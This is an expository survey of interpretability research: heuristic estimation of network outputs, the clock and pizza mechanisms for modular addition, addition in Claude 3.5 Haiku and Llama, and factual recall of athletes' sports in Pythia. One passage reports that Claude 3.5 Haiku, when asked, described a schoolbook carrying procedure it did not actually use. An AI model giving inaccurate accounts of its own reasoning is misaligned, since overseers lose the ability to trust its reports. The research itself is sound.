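Gabriel Wu had already tried such an estimate in *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024), on the same kind of transformer, trained to find the largest of ten different numbers. Wu's method works through the model one step at a time. At each step it summarises the possible values of a quantity, such as an attention score, by ten averages, one for each tenth of its distribution. When it combines two quantities, it often assumes they are independent. The whole calculation takes about three seconds.

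For a very well-trained model, it estimated that the average probability on the correct answer was 0.99992, and the true value was 0.99990. This is a weak test, because guessing 1 would have been almost as close. Wu also added random noise to the weights to produce 100 less accurate models. The estimates for these models followed the true values but were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. An estimate like this can be too high or too low, so it guarantees nothing, but it avoids the collapse that comes from assuming the worst at every step.

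Random sampling is a strong alternative: run the model on random inputs and count the correct answers to estimate its accuracy. For the model that finds the largest of four numbers, 10,000 random sequences would give the accuracy to within about 0.03 percentage points, with less than a thousandth of the computation that brute force needs. Twenty numbers would need hardly any more samples, because a large input domain doesn't make an average hard to estimate.

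Sampling also treats the model as a black box, and it is bad at finding rare failures. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a disaster that happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. Seeing it once would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knew that the conditions were independent could estimate each probability separately, using about three million samples in total, and multiply the results.

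The center, a research organisation that funded the work of Gross and colleagues, has built its research around a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. The conjecture is roughly that every network has an explanation no longer than the network, up to a constant factor, and that an algorithm given this explanation can estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling can in the same computing time. The algorithm must be "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces the estimate from the network's structure rather than generalising from examples. The center has no formal definition of "mechanistic", and it doesn't expect people to be able to read the explanations.

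This scheme still requires enumeration in some cases. Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits as input, but its output depends only on the first ten, and in no regular way. The explanation should identify those ten bits, but there is nothing more to explain, so the algorithm has to run all 1,024 combinations of them.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at the center (2026) estimated the average output of MLP-only networks with random weights, without running them on any input. Their method starts with the input distribution and calculates how each layer changes its averages, correlations and departures from a normal distribution. They proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, the method needs less computation than sampling, by a factor equal to the network's width. In tests on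 networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, it sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the operations.

These estimates work because the effects of random weights are predictable on average, even though the same unstructured noise ruined the worst-case proofs. Training introduces patterns that the method doesn't track, and *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that extending the method to trained networks will be much harder.

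Even a very small trained network can have too many possible inputs to list. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 weights. Some are recurrent networks trained to read a sequence of real numbers, one at a time, and find the position of the second-largest. The smallest of the three networks the center describes has 10 weights and reads two numbers. It divides all possible inputs into six regions and applies a simple linear formula in each, so the researchers could check the regions one by one. They calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, close to the measured rate. Estimating it as accurately by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

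They consider this a full understanding of the network, even though it is close to brute force. They wouldn't accept the same method for a much deeper network, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth and checking them all would soon take more information than the weights contain. For a network with 32 weights, they used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks, and did about as well as sampling.

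The next network they studied closely has 432 weights and 16 neurons. It reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers worked out what five of the neurons do. One of them approximately stores the largest positive number so far, leaving out the most recent. Most of the other eleven have denser connections, and the errors in the approximations grow as the neurons become more complex. The center couldn't use this partial explanation to estimate the network's accuracy as well as sampling does, and said that doing so would be "a major research breakthrough". In a talk in August 2026, Hilton, one of its researchers, still described matching sampling on models of this size as "surprisingly difficult".

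## Addition: listing every input pair, then explaining the layer

Researchers could write proofs about the transformers that find the largest of four numbers without explaining an MLP layer, because those models have none, but small transformers trained on modular addition do have one. Researchers worked out nearly everything else in the addition models in 2023, and the models became a standard test case for the field, but the MLP layer remained largely unexplained for almost two years.

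Modular addition wraps around at a fixed number p, as hours do on a clock face. For example, 10 + 3 = 1 when p = 12. There are only p² input pairs, so a computer can run them all in seconds.

### Adding by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers, a and b, modulo p = 113, which gives 12,769 input pairs. The model has four attention heads and an MLP layer of 512 neurons. It assigns a score to each possible answer c from 0 to 112.

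The embedding table arranges the numbers in circles. On each circle, the number a has coordinates cos(ka) and sin(ka), where k is the angle from each number to the next. This angle is 2π/p times a whole number, called the frequency, so p steps lead back to the start. The model relies on five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

To add a and b on a circle, the model adds their angles, using two identities from school trigonometry:

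cos(k(a+b)) = cos(ka)cos(kb) − sin(ka)sin(kb)

sin(k(a+b)) = sin(ka)cos(kb) + cos(ka)sin(kb)

The final matrices use these values to compute cos(k(a+b−c)) for every candidate c and add up the results for the five frequencies. All five waves peak where c is the correct sum, and they mostly cancel elsewhere.

The weights that convert the MLP layer's neuron activations into scores make the scores depend almost entirely on ten directions in those activations, a sine and a cosine direction for each frequency. Along each direction, a multiple of cos(k(a+b)) or sin(k(a+b)) accounts for more than 90% of the variation across input pairs. When Nanda and colleagues discarded everything outside the ten directions, the model's loss halved. Removing the ten directions instead made the model do worse than random guessing.

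They also fitted polynomials to the recorded activations of single neurons. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a polynomial in the sines and cosines of one frequency, with products such as cos(ka)cos(kb), accounts for over 85% of the variation in activation. Replacing all 433 with their polynomials raised the loss by only 3%. But the neurons use ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and a ReLU neuron doesn't multiply its inputs together. Two of the attention heads supply some of the products, and the polynomials don't explain how the layer produces the rest.

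### Adding by averaging

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar transformers with p = 59 (3,481 input pairs) and found a second algorithm. In some models, they fixed the attention so that it only adds the vectors for a and b, which leaves all the nonlinear computation to the MLP layer.

The average of two points on a circle is the midpoint between them. Its first coordinate is

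½[cos(ka) + cos(kb)] = cos(k(a−b)/2) · cos(k(a+b)/2)

and the second is the same with a sine in the last factor. So the direction of the midpoint depends on half the sum, and its distance from the centre depends on the difference. On a clock face, 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 7 and 9 all add up to 4. The first two midpoints lie towards 2 and the third lies towards 8, directly opposite, so all three are on one line through the centre. Every possible sum has such a line, and the region nearest to it forms two opposite slices. Zhong and colleagues therefore call this the pizza algorithm, and they call the rotation method the clock algorithm.

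To find the right slice, the MLP layer has to double the midpoint's angle, from k(a+b)/2 to k(a+b). Doubling also merges opposite slices, because twice a half turn is a full turn. For one circle, the two algorithms give these scores:

clock: cos(k(a+b−c))

pizza: |cos(k(a−b)/2)| · cos(k(a+b−c))

The extra factor is the pizza algorithm's weakness. On a clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. Both midpoints fall on the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10, so no later layer can distinguish the two pairs. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close, and for those pairs every score from that circle is near zero. Several circles help because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. When the researchers left only one circle in the embeddings, the model got 32.8% of pairs right, and with three it got 91.4%.

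Clock models and pizza models both get every pair right, so their answers are identical, but their scores differ. After isolating one circle in a pizza model, Zhong and colleagues compared both formulas with all 59³ = 205,379 scores. The pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation and the clock formula for about 75%. A record of inputs and outputs can therefore distinguish two mechanisms if it includes enough of the output.

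Zhong and colleagues also had a partial idea of how an MLP could double an angle. The expression |cos t| − |sin t| stays within about 0.17 of cos 2t, and ReLU neurons can easily compute absolute values. In a related network with an extra layer, they wrote out the coefficients of 44 neurons and evaluated their weighted sum over the full range of angles. The sum closely followed a cosine of twice the angle, which confirmed that the neurons double the angle but didn't explain why 44 irregular-looking sets of coefficients add up to such a smooth curve.

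### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained why in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*. They trained 151 transformers with fixed attention from different random starting points, again with p = 59 and 512 neurons, and studied one closely. That model gets all 3,481 input pairs right and uses the frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22.

For most neurons in this model, a single frequency accounts for more than 96% of the variation in the neuron's input and more than 98% of the variation in its output weights. It is almost always the same frequency in both places. Two phases, which measure how far a wave is shifted, then describe most of what a neuron does. Apart from scaling, a neuron with input phase φ and output phase ψ adds the following to the score of c:

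ReLU[cos(k(a−b)/2) · cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + ψ)

The ReLU part is the neuron's activation, and the last cosine is its output weight for c. In the trained model, ψ is almost exactly 2φ. For frequency 12, a line with slope 2 fits the phases with an R² above 0.99, where R² is the share of variation the line accounts for. The phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle, with an average gap of about three degrees.

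Since cos(k(a−b)/2) is the same for all neurons of one frequency, its absolute value can move outside the ReLU. That leaves a sum over neurons that differ mainly in φ. Yip and colleagues replaced the sum with an integral, as if the layer had infinitely many neurons covering every phase:

I = ∫ ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ, from −π to π

To solve it, let θ = k(a+b)/2 + φ. The function repeats every 2π, so the limits can stay where they are. ReLU removes the part where cos θ is negative, which leaves the range from −π/2 to π/2:

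I = ∫ cos θ · cos(2θ − k(a+b−c)) dθ, from −π/2 to π/2

The second cosine expands to cos 2θ cos(k(a+b−c)) + sin 2θ sin(k(a+b−c)). The term with sin 2θ contributes nothing, because its values at θ and −θ cancel. In the other term, cos(k(a+b−c)) doesn't depend on θ and moves outside the integral:

I = cos(k(a+b−c)) · ∫ cos θ cos 2θ dθ = (2/3) cos(k(a+b−c))

The last step uses cos θ cos 2θ = ½(cos θ + cos 3θ), whose integral over this range is ½(2 − 2/3) = 2/3. If cos(k(a−b)/2) is negative, ReLU keeps the other half of the circle, but the integral is the same because shifting φ by half a turn shifts 2φ by a full turn. Multiplying I by |cos(k(a−b)/2)| gives the pizza formula.

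The derivation depends on each neuron's output phase being twice its input phase. For a given a and b, the most active neurons are those whose input phase nearly cancels k(a+b)/2. Because of the doubling, each of these neurons adds a wave over the candidates c that peaks near a+b. Less active neurons add waves that peak too early or too late, and the early and late errors cancel.

A real layer has a limited number of neurons, so it can only approximate the integral, like filling the area under a curve with rectangles. If the neurons of one frequency are sorted by phase, each provides one rectangle. The rectangle's height is the value of the curve at the neuron's phase, and its width comes from the size of the neuron's weights. When a, b and c are all zero, the curve is ReLU[cos φ]cos 2φ. It has a central hump with an area of 0.94 and a dip on each side. The two dips together subtract 0.28,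 leaving 2/3.

This explains the 44 irregular coefficients, at least in outline. The exact phases don't matter much as long as the rectangles cover the circle, just as an estimate of an area doesn't depend on exactly where one draws the strips.

### What the account guarantees

Yip and colleagues measured how closely the rectangles match the integral by running every input, then proved an upper bound on the error using only the weights. They first split ReLU(x) into x/2 and |x|/2. At a neuron's main frequency, the x/2 part integrates to zero, so the |x|/2 part must produce the answer. The errors below are for the |x|/2 part, as a fraction of the integral's average size.

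| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured error | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Proved limit | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The curve's slope is never steeper than 2, so at a distance d from a neuron's phase, the curve differs from the height of the neuron's rectangle by at most 2d. The proof adds this up over all the rectangles and allows for phases that aren't exactly doubled, which gives a limit that holds for every a, b and c. The number of steps in the calculation is proportional to the number of neurons, however many input pairs there are. The researchers wanted a short calculation because they judged their understanding by the length of a proof, the measure used for the largest-of-four models.

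All four limits are informative because they are below 1, the error from predicting zero for everything, but they are 11 to 16 times the measured errors. The errors partly cancel where the rectangles are crowded in one stretch of the circle and sparse in the next, but the proof has to assume that they add up. The researchers don't know how to calculate the cancellation with little computation. Proofs about the largest of four numbers had much the same problem.

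An appendix gives a less favourable result for the whole ReLU function. Predicting zero, the baseline with no explanation, gives an average error of 0.42. The best upper limit on the error for frequency 12 is 0.55, which is worse than that baseline, while the limits for the other three frequencies are between 0.34 and 0.40. Yip and colleagues reasonably handle the x/2 part of ReLU separately, because it is linear and a small table can store it exactly as one contribution from a plus one from b. But the proof also leaves out the neurons' biases and the path that bypasses the MLP layer, so it doesn't yet guarantee any accuracy for the whole model.

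The account fits most of the 151 models. In 100 of them, every neuron has the same main frequency in its input and its output, ignoring neurons whose input is mostly constant. In 27 more, fewer than ten neurons have frequencies that don't match. In the other 24, ten or more don't match, and the integral may not describe those models. Of the 100, 78 have output phases close to double the input phases at every frequency, but only 54 have roughly even spacing by the researchers' test. Uneven spacing seems to matter little, since the measured errors were all below 0.1 for 295 of the 358 combinations of model and frequency.

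### A repair for opposite numbers

The integral leads to the pizza formula, but the clock formula better fits the scores of the model that Yip and colleagues studied (R² of 0.98, versus 0.86 for the pizza formula). When the researchers kept only the |x|/2 part of each neuron, the pizza formula fit better (0.99, versus 0.85 for the clock formula). So the x/2 part, which contributes nothing at the main frequency, must be adding something else.

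It comes from the few per cent of each neuron's input that doesn't belong to the main frequency. The second-largest component is nearly always at double that frequency. Neurons with a main frequency of 12 have a secondary frequency of 24, and those with 22 have one of 44, which is equivalent to 15 when p is 59. The phase of the secondary component is twice the main phase plus half a turn. An integral like the one above gives its contribution to the score, again apart from scaling:

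−(π/2) cos(k(a−b)) · cos(k(a+b−c))

When a and b are opposite on the circle, k(a−b) is half a turn and its cosine is −1. The main term is then zero, but the contribution raises the correct answer's score. When a and b are equal, the contribution lowers that score, but the main term is at its largest. If the contribution is a quarter as strong as the main term, the factor multiplying cos(k(a+b−c)) varies between 0.25 and 0.75 instead of between 0 and 1, and the scores look much more like a clock's. Across the other models, about 84% of neurons had a secondary frequency double the main one.

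Enumeration had partly uncovered this mechanism. Zhong and colleagues had noticed circles of double the frequency in their model's embeddings, which they called accompanying pizzas, and had written down a formula for their effect that is the same as the one above apart from a constant. But they concluded that these circles play no significant role in the final model, because it still got 99.7% of pairs right without them. Accuracy depends only on which answer has the highest score, so removing a mechanism that mainly changes the margin hardly affects it. And when they tested the pizza formula on one circle at a time, they removed the accompanying circle before measuring the scores.

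The two groups' models may also differ. Zhong and colleagues trained theirs with a much stronger penalty on large weights, and they suspected that this penalty prunes the accompanying circles late in training. Either way, Yip and colleagues added that the repair happens in the same neurons that run the main algorithm, through the other half of the ReLU.

Their method will be hard to apply elsewhere because it needs neurons that can be ordered along a single variable, with activations that change smoothly from one neuron to the next. The researchers also describe the work as highly labour-intensive. Research on modular addition has continued. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies how training reliably produces these circular features from random weights. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock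 and pizza networks both implement an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. If so, whether two networks share a mechanism depends on how detailed the description is.

### Two-digit addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Ordinary addition has no p to limit the inputs. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) points out that there are ten billion pairs of five-digit numbers and suggests that testing them all may be infeasible. At a million sums a second, a small model would finish in under three hours, but testing every pair soon becomes impractical for longer numbers. Random sampling could easily miss cases such as 55555 + 44445, where a carry passes through every digit, because they make up only 0.002% of five-digit sums.

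In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, completes two-digit sums such as "calc: 36+59=". They worked with features from a transcoder, a separate network trained to stand in for the model's MLP layers. The domain was small enough that, to find out what a feature does, they could run the prompt with all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 and plot the feature's activity at the equals sign on a 100-by-100 grid. In these operand plots, a horizontal or vertical band means the feature responds to one of the two numbers, a diagonal band means it responds to their sum, and a regular lattice of dots means it responds to final digits.

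For 36 + 59, Lindsey and colleagues found two parallel paths. In the first, which estimates the sum, features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. In the second, which computes the final digit, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the model's answer.

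The feature for 6 and 9 works like one entry in a memorised addition table. It is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, in either order, which covers 200 of the 10,000 points on the grid. Since order doesn't matter, 55 such features would cover every pair of final digits.

This extra step is needed for a mathematical reason. Suppose a feature adds a contribution from the first number to a contribution from the second, and is active when the total is above zero. If it is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because the same four contributions make up both pairs of totals. No such feature can therefore respond only to a sum of 5. A layer can, however, have features for particular pairs of digits, and a later layer can combine those that lead to the same sum. Neurons in the modular addition networks have the same restriction. None of them responds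 to a+b alone, and the dependence on a−b shrinks only when the network adds many neurons' outputs together.

An operand plot completely describes what a feature does on its grid, but it contains no information about other text. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in some surprising places. In an academic citation, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the answer was 36 + 1959 = 1995. In a table of astronomical measurements, the feature was active where the model had to predict the end of a period that began at minute 6 and lasted 38 or 39 minutes. To check the citation case, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, and the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. They found these cases by reading ordinary texts in which the feature was active, which a list of two-digit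 sums would not have included.

The model did not describe its own method accurately. When asked how it got 95, it described the schoolbook procedure of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But the researchers found that it had reached 95 through the same two parallel paths it used when given only the sum.

All this describes the transcoder's features, and the experiments support the view that the model has something equivalent. How Claude's own neurons compute a final digit is still unknown. They might store a table of digit pairs or work more like the modular addition networks, and an operand plot of a transcoder feature could look much the same in either case.

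### The addition neurons in Llama

Because Llama-3.1-8B is an open model, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) could look at its neurons directly in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They used questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model converts August to 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14 in layer 18, and converts 14 to February in later layers. It does not rotate August by six places, even though it represents the months in a circle, as earlier researchers had found, and small transformers add by rotation.

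Feucht and colleagues showed this by copying part of the layer's output from one prompt into another. When they copied it from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Copying in the other direction made it answer 14, or sometimes 114. Even when the model answered a month question incorrectly, such as twenty months after October, copying the signal into an addition prompt produced the correct sum, here 30, in 63% of cases. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

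The model represents each number on several circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account from the interpretability company where much of the team works, gives the example of 17, which is at 1 on the circle of period 2, 2 on that of period 5, 7 on that of period 10 and 17 on that of period 100. The layer adds separately on each circle. For 6 + 8, it gets 0 on the first circle and 4 on the next two, and together with the larger circles these positions identify 14. The small circles help distinguish neighbouring numbers, which are close together on a large circle. When Feucht and colleagues switched off just the two neurons for period 2, the model's predictions spread to neighbouring answers that were odd instead of even, or the reverse.

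The layer does most of this computation with 28 neurons, about 0.2% of its total, and the model uses the same ones for plain sums, months, weekdays and hours. Switching them off cut accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer cut it only to 86%. Most of the errors in the second case were on pairs of large numbers, so the researchers have probably missed some neurons with long periods.

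As in the modular addition networks, each neuron belongs to one period, and the outputs of a group add up to a vector whose angle encodes the sum. The neurons are of a different type, because Llama's MLP layers multiply two weighted sums together. In questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons receive one number through the first weighted sum and the other number through the second. Each of these neurons therefore does on its own the multiplication that ReLU neurons can do only as a group.

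Llama's period-10 circle and Claude's table of digit pairs both produce the final digit of a sum. It isn't clear whether the two models add differently or whether transcoders and neurons give different views of similar computations. The researchers had to make the circles ten times their natural size to change Llama's answer, which suggests that the circles alone may not fully control later layers. They also didn't examine how those layers turn 14 into February, so that step remains a black box.

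## Athletes and their sports: isolating a lookup inside Pythia

A layer that recalls facts about people may not contain a rule for researchers to find, as a layer that adds numbers might, because nothing about the name "Michael Jordan" implies basketball. The model has to memorise the fact, and it usually can't attach the fact to a single token, since many people share a first name or a surname. For example, "Adam" could refer to Adam Smith or Adam Driver, and "Smith" to Adam Smith or Will Smith.

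In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to explain how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sports athletes play. They expected facts to involve a lot of superposition, because a model always has more facts to learn and so gains from packing them into shared neurons. They did well at the first step, which was to work out which layers recall the sport, what those layers receive and what they pass on. They then largely failed to explain the neurons.

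### The task

Each prompt had two lines. The first was always "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". The second was unfinished, for example "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and the model had to continue it with "basketball". The example on the first line made the model much more accurate. Without it, the model gave a lot of probability to continuations such as "his" or "her". The researchers chose golf for the example to avoid favouring baseball, basketball or American football, the three sports played by the athletes in the task.

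They started with a larger list of athletes from Wikidata, a public database, and kept the 1,500 for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. Pythia 2.8B was the smallest model that could do the task well for many athletes.

This filter guarantees that the full model's accuracy on the task is 100%. It may also have let in some lucky guesses. Google DeepMind gives the example of a thousand athletes whose sports the model hasn't memorized. If the model picked one of the three sports at random for each of them, about 333 would pass, and their correct answers would look the same as those retrieved from stored facts. The 50% threshold should keep many of these guesses out, since a model with no stored answer will often divide its probability among the sports and leave each with less than half. It can't exclude a high-probability guess based on a clue such as the cultural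 origin of a name.

### Tracing the answer backwards

The team worked backwards from the last token of the prompt. Their main tool was path patching, a form of ablation that changes a component's output along only one route through the model. For a prompt about the basketball player Tim Duncan, they also ran the model on a prompt about an athlete from another sport, such as the baseball player George Brett, and recorded the activations. They then took one attention head or MLP layer at the last token and replaced its output in the Duncan prompt with its output in the Brett prompt. Only the final step, which turns the residual stream into scores for the next token, received the replacement, while the components in between still received the original. If the gap between the scores for basketball and baseball shrank, the component had been contributing directly to the answer.

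Few components had much direct effect. The most informative were six attention heads, the strongest of which was head 20 in layer 16 (L16H20, counting layers and heads from zero). From the last token of the prompt, these heads mostly attend to the last token of the athlete's name. Otherwise they usually attend to a line break or the marker at the start of the text, where heads often attend when they have nothing to copy. Since their outputs push the scores towards the right sport without further processing, the residual stream at the name must already encode the sport.

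The researchers next patched the information that these heads read from the name. Much of the other five heads' effect came from what L16H20 had already written there. L16H20 therefore both carries the sport to the end of the prompt and writes a version of it at the name, which other heads then carry to the end. It gets its own information mostly from earlier MLP layers at the name. *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports a similar concentration in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, where a single attention head reads out facts.

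### A probe made from one head's weights

These results suggested that a single calculation could replace everything that happens after the lookup. For each sport s, the team computed

score(s) = U(s)ᵀ W_OV (x − x̄)

where x is the residual stream at the last token of the name, just before layer 16, and x̄ is its average. Apart from the subtraction, this is the formula for the effect grid of L16H20, with the residual stream in place of a token's embedding and the sport s as the candidate for the next token. The sport with the highest score is the prediction.

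The formula is a linear probe, but the researchers derived it from the model's weights instead of training it on labelled examples. It replaces the second half of the model's 32 layers at the name position and all the processing at later positions, and it gives the right sport for 98% of the athletes. The team suspects that long names account for some of the errors. If a name has five tokens and the model recognises the athlete after four, L16H20 may attend to the fourth token, while the probe always reads the fifth.

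For much of the project, the team had used a quicker method, training an ordinary linear probe at the last token of the name. A trained probe works just as well for locating the lookup. But it can overfit, it leaves fewer labelled athletes for other tests, and it doesn't show how the model itself reads the sport. The probe from L16H20 avoids these problems, although it requires finding the right head first.

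Even so, the probe's task is easier than the model's. The probe chooses among three sports, whereas the model chooses among about 50,000 tokens and also has to determine that the answer should be a sport. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied this step in the same model, using 106 prompts about ten kinds of fact. They found that some heads read attributes from the athlete's name, while others read the words "plays the sport of" and raise the scores of many sports, whoever the athlete is. Late MLP layers also raise many sports at once. The correct answer gets the highest score because it is the one that all these contributions support. After "Tom Brady plays the sport of", the model's first choice is "football", but "golf", "baseball", "quarterback" and "hockey" are also in its top six.

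Path patching on the gap between the logits for two sports mostly misses the effect of heads that raise both, because raising both equally leaves the gap unchanged. That is acceptable for finding where the model recalls the athlete's sport, but the resulting circuit doesn't explain the whole prediction.

Chughtai and colleagues also found that the heads reading the name "misfire". For example, when the prompt is about which country Michael Jordan is from, at least one head still extracts basketball. The sport is therefore available at the name even when the prompt is about something else, as one would expect if earlier layers look it up automatically.

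### Cutting the lookup down to five layers

The researchers then applied the probe at earlier layers. It was already right for about 90% of the athletes after layer 6, and its accuracy levelled off around layer 8. So most of the lookup happens in roughly the first quarter of the model.

To test whether the model needed the first line's hint about sport, they deleted all the text before the name, leaving only a start-of-text marker followed by, for example, "George Brett". The probe did only slightly worse, so the model looks up Brett's sport when it processes his name, whether or not anything else in the text is about sport.

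For most athletes, the last token of the surname isn't enough to determine the sport, so some attention heads have to bring information from the rest of the name to that token's position. Accuracy collapsed when the team ablated the attention heads in layer 0 or layer 1, but fell only a little when they replaced the output of every attention head from layer 2 onwards with its average. The heads therefore gather nearly all the necessary information before layer 2.

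The circuit that remains has three parts. The first two layers join the tokens of the name at its last position. MLP layers 2 to 6, with no attention between them, then perform the lookup by converting the joined tokens into a vector in which the sport is easy to read. Nanda and colleagues call this vector a multi-token embedding, because it does for a whole name what the embedding table does for a token. Finally, the probe reads off the sport.

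The table below shows how accuracy falls as the simplifications accumulate. The last row also removes the MLP in layer 1 by replacing its output with an average.

| What remains of the model before the probe | Probe after layer 6 | Probe after layer 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, with the full prompt | about 90% | 98% |
| Only the name, with no attention from layer 2 | 85% | 94% |
| The same, without the MLP in layer 1 | 81% | 90% |

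Removing the context and the later attention heads lowers accuracy by about five percentage points, and removing the MLP in layer 1 lowers it by another four. Stopping at layer 6 instead of layer 15 reduces it by eight or nine points in every row, more than either removal. Of 1,500 athletes, the 85% version would misclassify about 225 and the 94% version about 90.

### Names of two tokens

The first part of the circuit simplifies further for athletes whose first name and surname are one token each. Pythia's first MLP acts as a second embedding table, so once the MLP in layer 1 is removed, attention is the only other operation before the lookup. The team fixed each head's attention to each position at its average over athletes. Each head then just multiplies the vectors it copies by constant matrices and adds the results.

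The input to the lookup is then

x = F(first name) + L(last name) + c

L(t) = E(t) + M(t)

F(t) = A₀E(t) + A₁[E(t) + M(t)]

E(t) is the ordinary embedding of token t, and M(t) is its entry in the second table, the output of the first MLP. The matrices A₀ and A₁ combine the attention heads of layers 0 and 1, weighted by how much they attend on average from the last name to the first. The constant c comes from the start-of-text marker. Fixing the attention had little effect on accuracy beyond the loss from removing the MLP in layer 1.

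F and L are both lookup tables with one entry per token in the vocabulary. Their entries lie in different parts of the space, so the model can distinguish Duncan as a first name from Duncan as a surname. Adding an entry from each table gives the representation of a pair of tokens, so the two tables need only about 100,000 rows in total, compared with 2.5 billion for a table of every pair.

Because the joining step only adds the names' contributions together, a linear probe applied directly to x couldn't give a high basketball score to both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan and a low one to both "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan". For the same reason, a feature that just adds contributions from two numbers can't respond only to a sum of 5. Recognising a particular combination of names requires a nonlinear step, which has to come from the MLP layers that follow.

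The team suspected that longer names could also reduce to a sum, with a separate table for each position, but didn't test this, so their result leaves out many athletes. Other researchers later rebuilt the circuit in AutoCircuit, a software library for testing circuits, and used three-token names because these gave them more data. According to their notes in AutoCircuit's *Sports players official*, they therefore had to keep the whole first part of the circuit instead of using the two tables.

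### From strings to known names

The athlete lookup has a small input domain partly because of Pythia's architecture. Pythia's attention heads can't use later tokens, so the vector at the end of a name can't depend on the words that follow it, including "plays the sport of", which specifies the fact to recall. The name-only experiment showed that the text before the name has little effect. The lookup's input therefore depends mostly on the name, and the researchers restricted the names to athletes the model knows.

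With only 1,500 names, someone could easily record the lookup's output for each. Each output vector has 2,560 numbers, so the record would contain about 3.8 million. The five MLP layers have about 262 million weights, almost 70 times as many. For the first MLP, by contrast, the complete table is larger than the layer. But the athlete table is small because it covers so little of what the five layers do. Nanda and colleagues expect that even Pythia 2.8B stores more than 50,000 facts, and the same layers also process all the text unrelated to facts about people.

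The output vectors also contain more than sports. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), whose broader account of factual recall the athlete circuit largely confirms, translated the vector at the end of a name into the tokens it most resembled. For the hockey player Mark Messier, the results in one of GPT-2's later layers included "NHL", "Rangers" and "Canucks" as well as "hockey". A list of each athlete's sport, which takes about 300 bytes to store for 1,500 athletes and three sports, therefore describes only a small part of the output.

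A table indexed by name will also fail when two people share a name, as more than one famous Michael Jordan does. Nanda and colleagues guess that the model either ignores the less famous person or produces a combined vector, which later layers separate using the context. If the vector is combined, the table would still describe the lookup correctly, but it would be wrong to read its entry as being about one person.

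The part of the argument that depends on architecture doesn't carry over to every language model. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) studies models that fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text and can attend in both directions. In LLaDA-8B, the attention heads in the first layer bring the wording of the question to the position of the name. When the researchers allowed the name to attend only to that wording, the first attention layer kept 84% of its effect on recall. The next eight MLP layers look up the fact from the mixture of name and wording. A table for those layers would need a separate entry for every way of asking about every name, so its domain would be much harder to list.

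### How sharp the boundary is

The model has no sharp boundary at layer 6, even though the five-layer lookup looks like a distinct component. Google DeepMind reports that almost any endpoint from layer 4 to layer 15 would have been reasonable. The simplified circuit matched the model better with each layer the team added, and the improvement began to slow at around layer 5. The team chose an early endpoint to study the lookup itself, and believes that the MLPs after layer 6 mostly strengthen a sport signal that is already there.

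This is plausible, but it doesn't fully explain the accuracy figures. If later layers only amplified every sport signal by the same factor, the ranking of the three sports wouldn't change and accuracy would stay the same, but it rises from 85% to 94%. The later layers therefore change the answer for almost one athlete in ten. They may complete the lookup, or they may move a signal that was already present into the direction that L16H20 reads. We can't tell which from the accuracy figures, and a box that stops at layer 6 excludes this step.

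The start of the lookup is just as unclear. The embedding of a surname often contains some information about sport before the model has done any processing, for instance when a famous athlete has an unusual surname. The team therefore claims only that most of the accuracy beyond a guess from the last token alone appears after the model has combined the tokens of the name. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) places some of the information earlier than the five-layer box would suggest. In GPT-2 small, it identifies parts of the first MLP layer that respond to "obe" and "Bryant" in "Kobe Bryant", and suppressing both reduced the probability of "basketball" the most. That experiment covered only two athletes, in a different model, but it is a reason not to assume that the lookup of a fact begins where a researcher starts the box.

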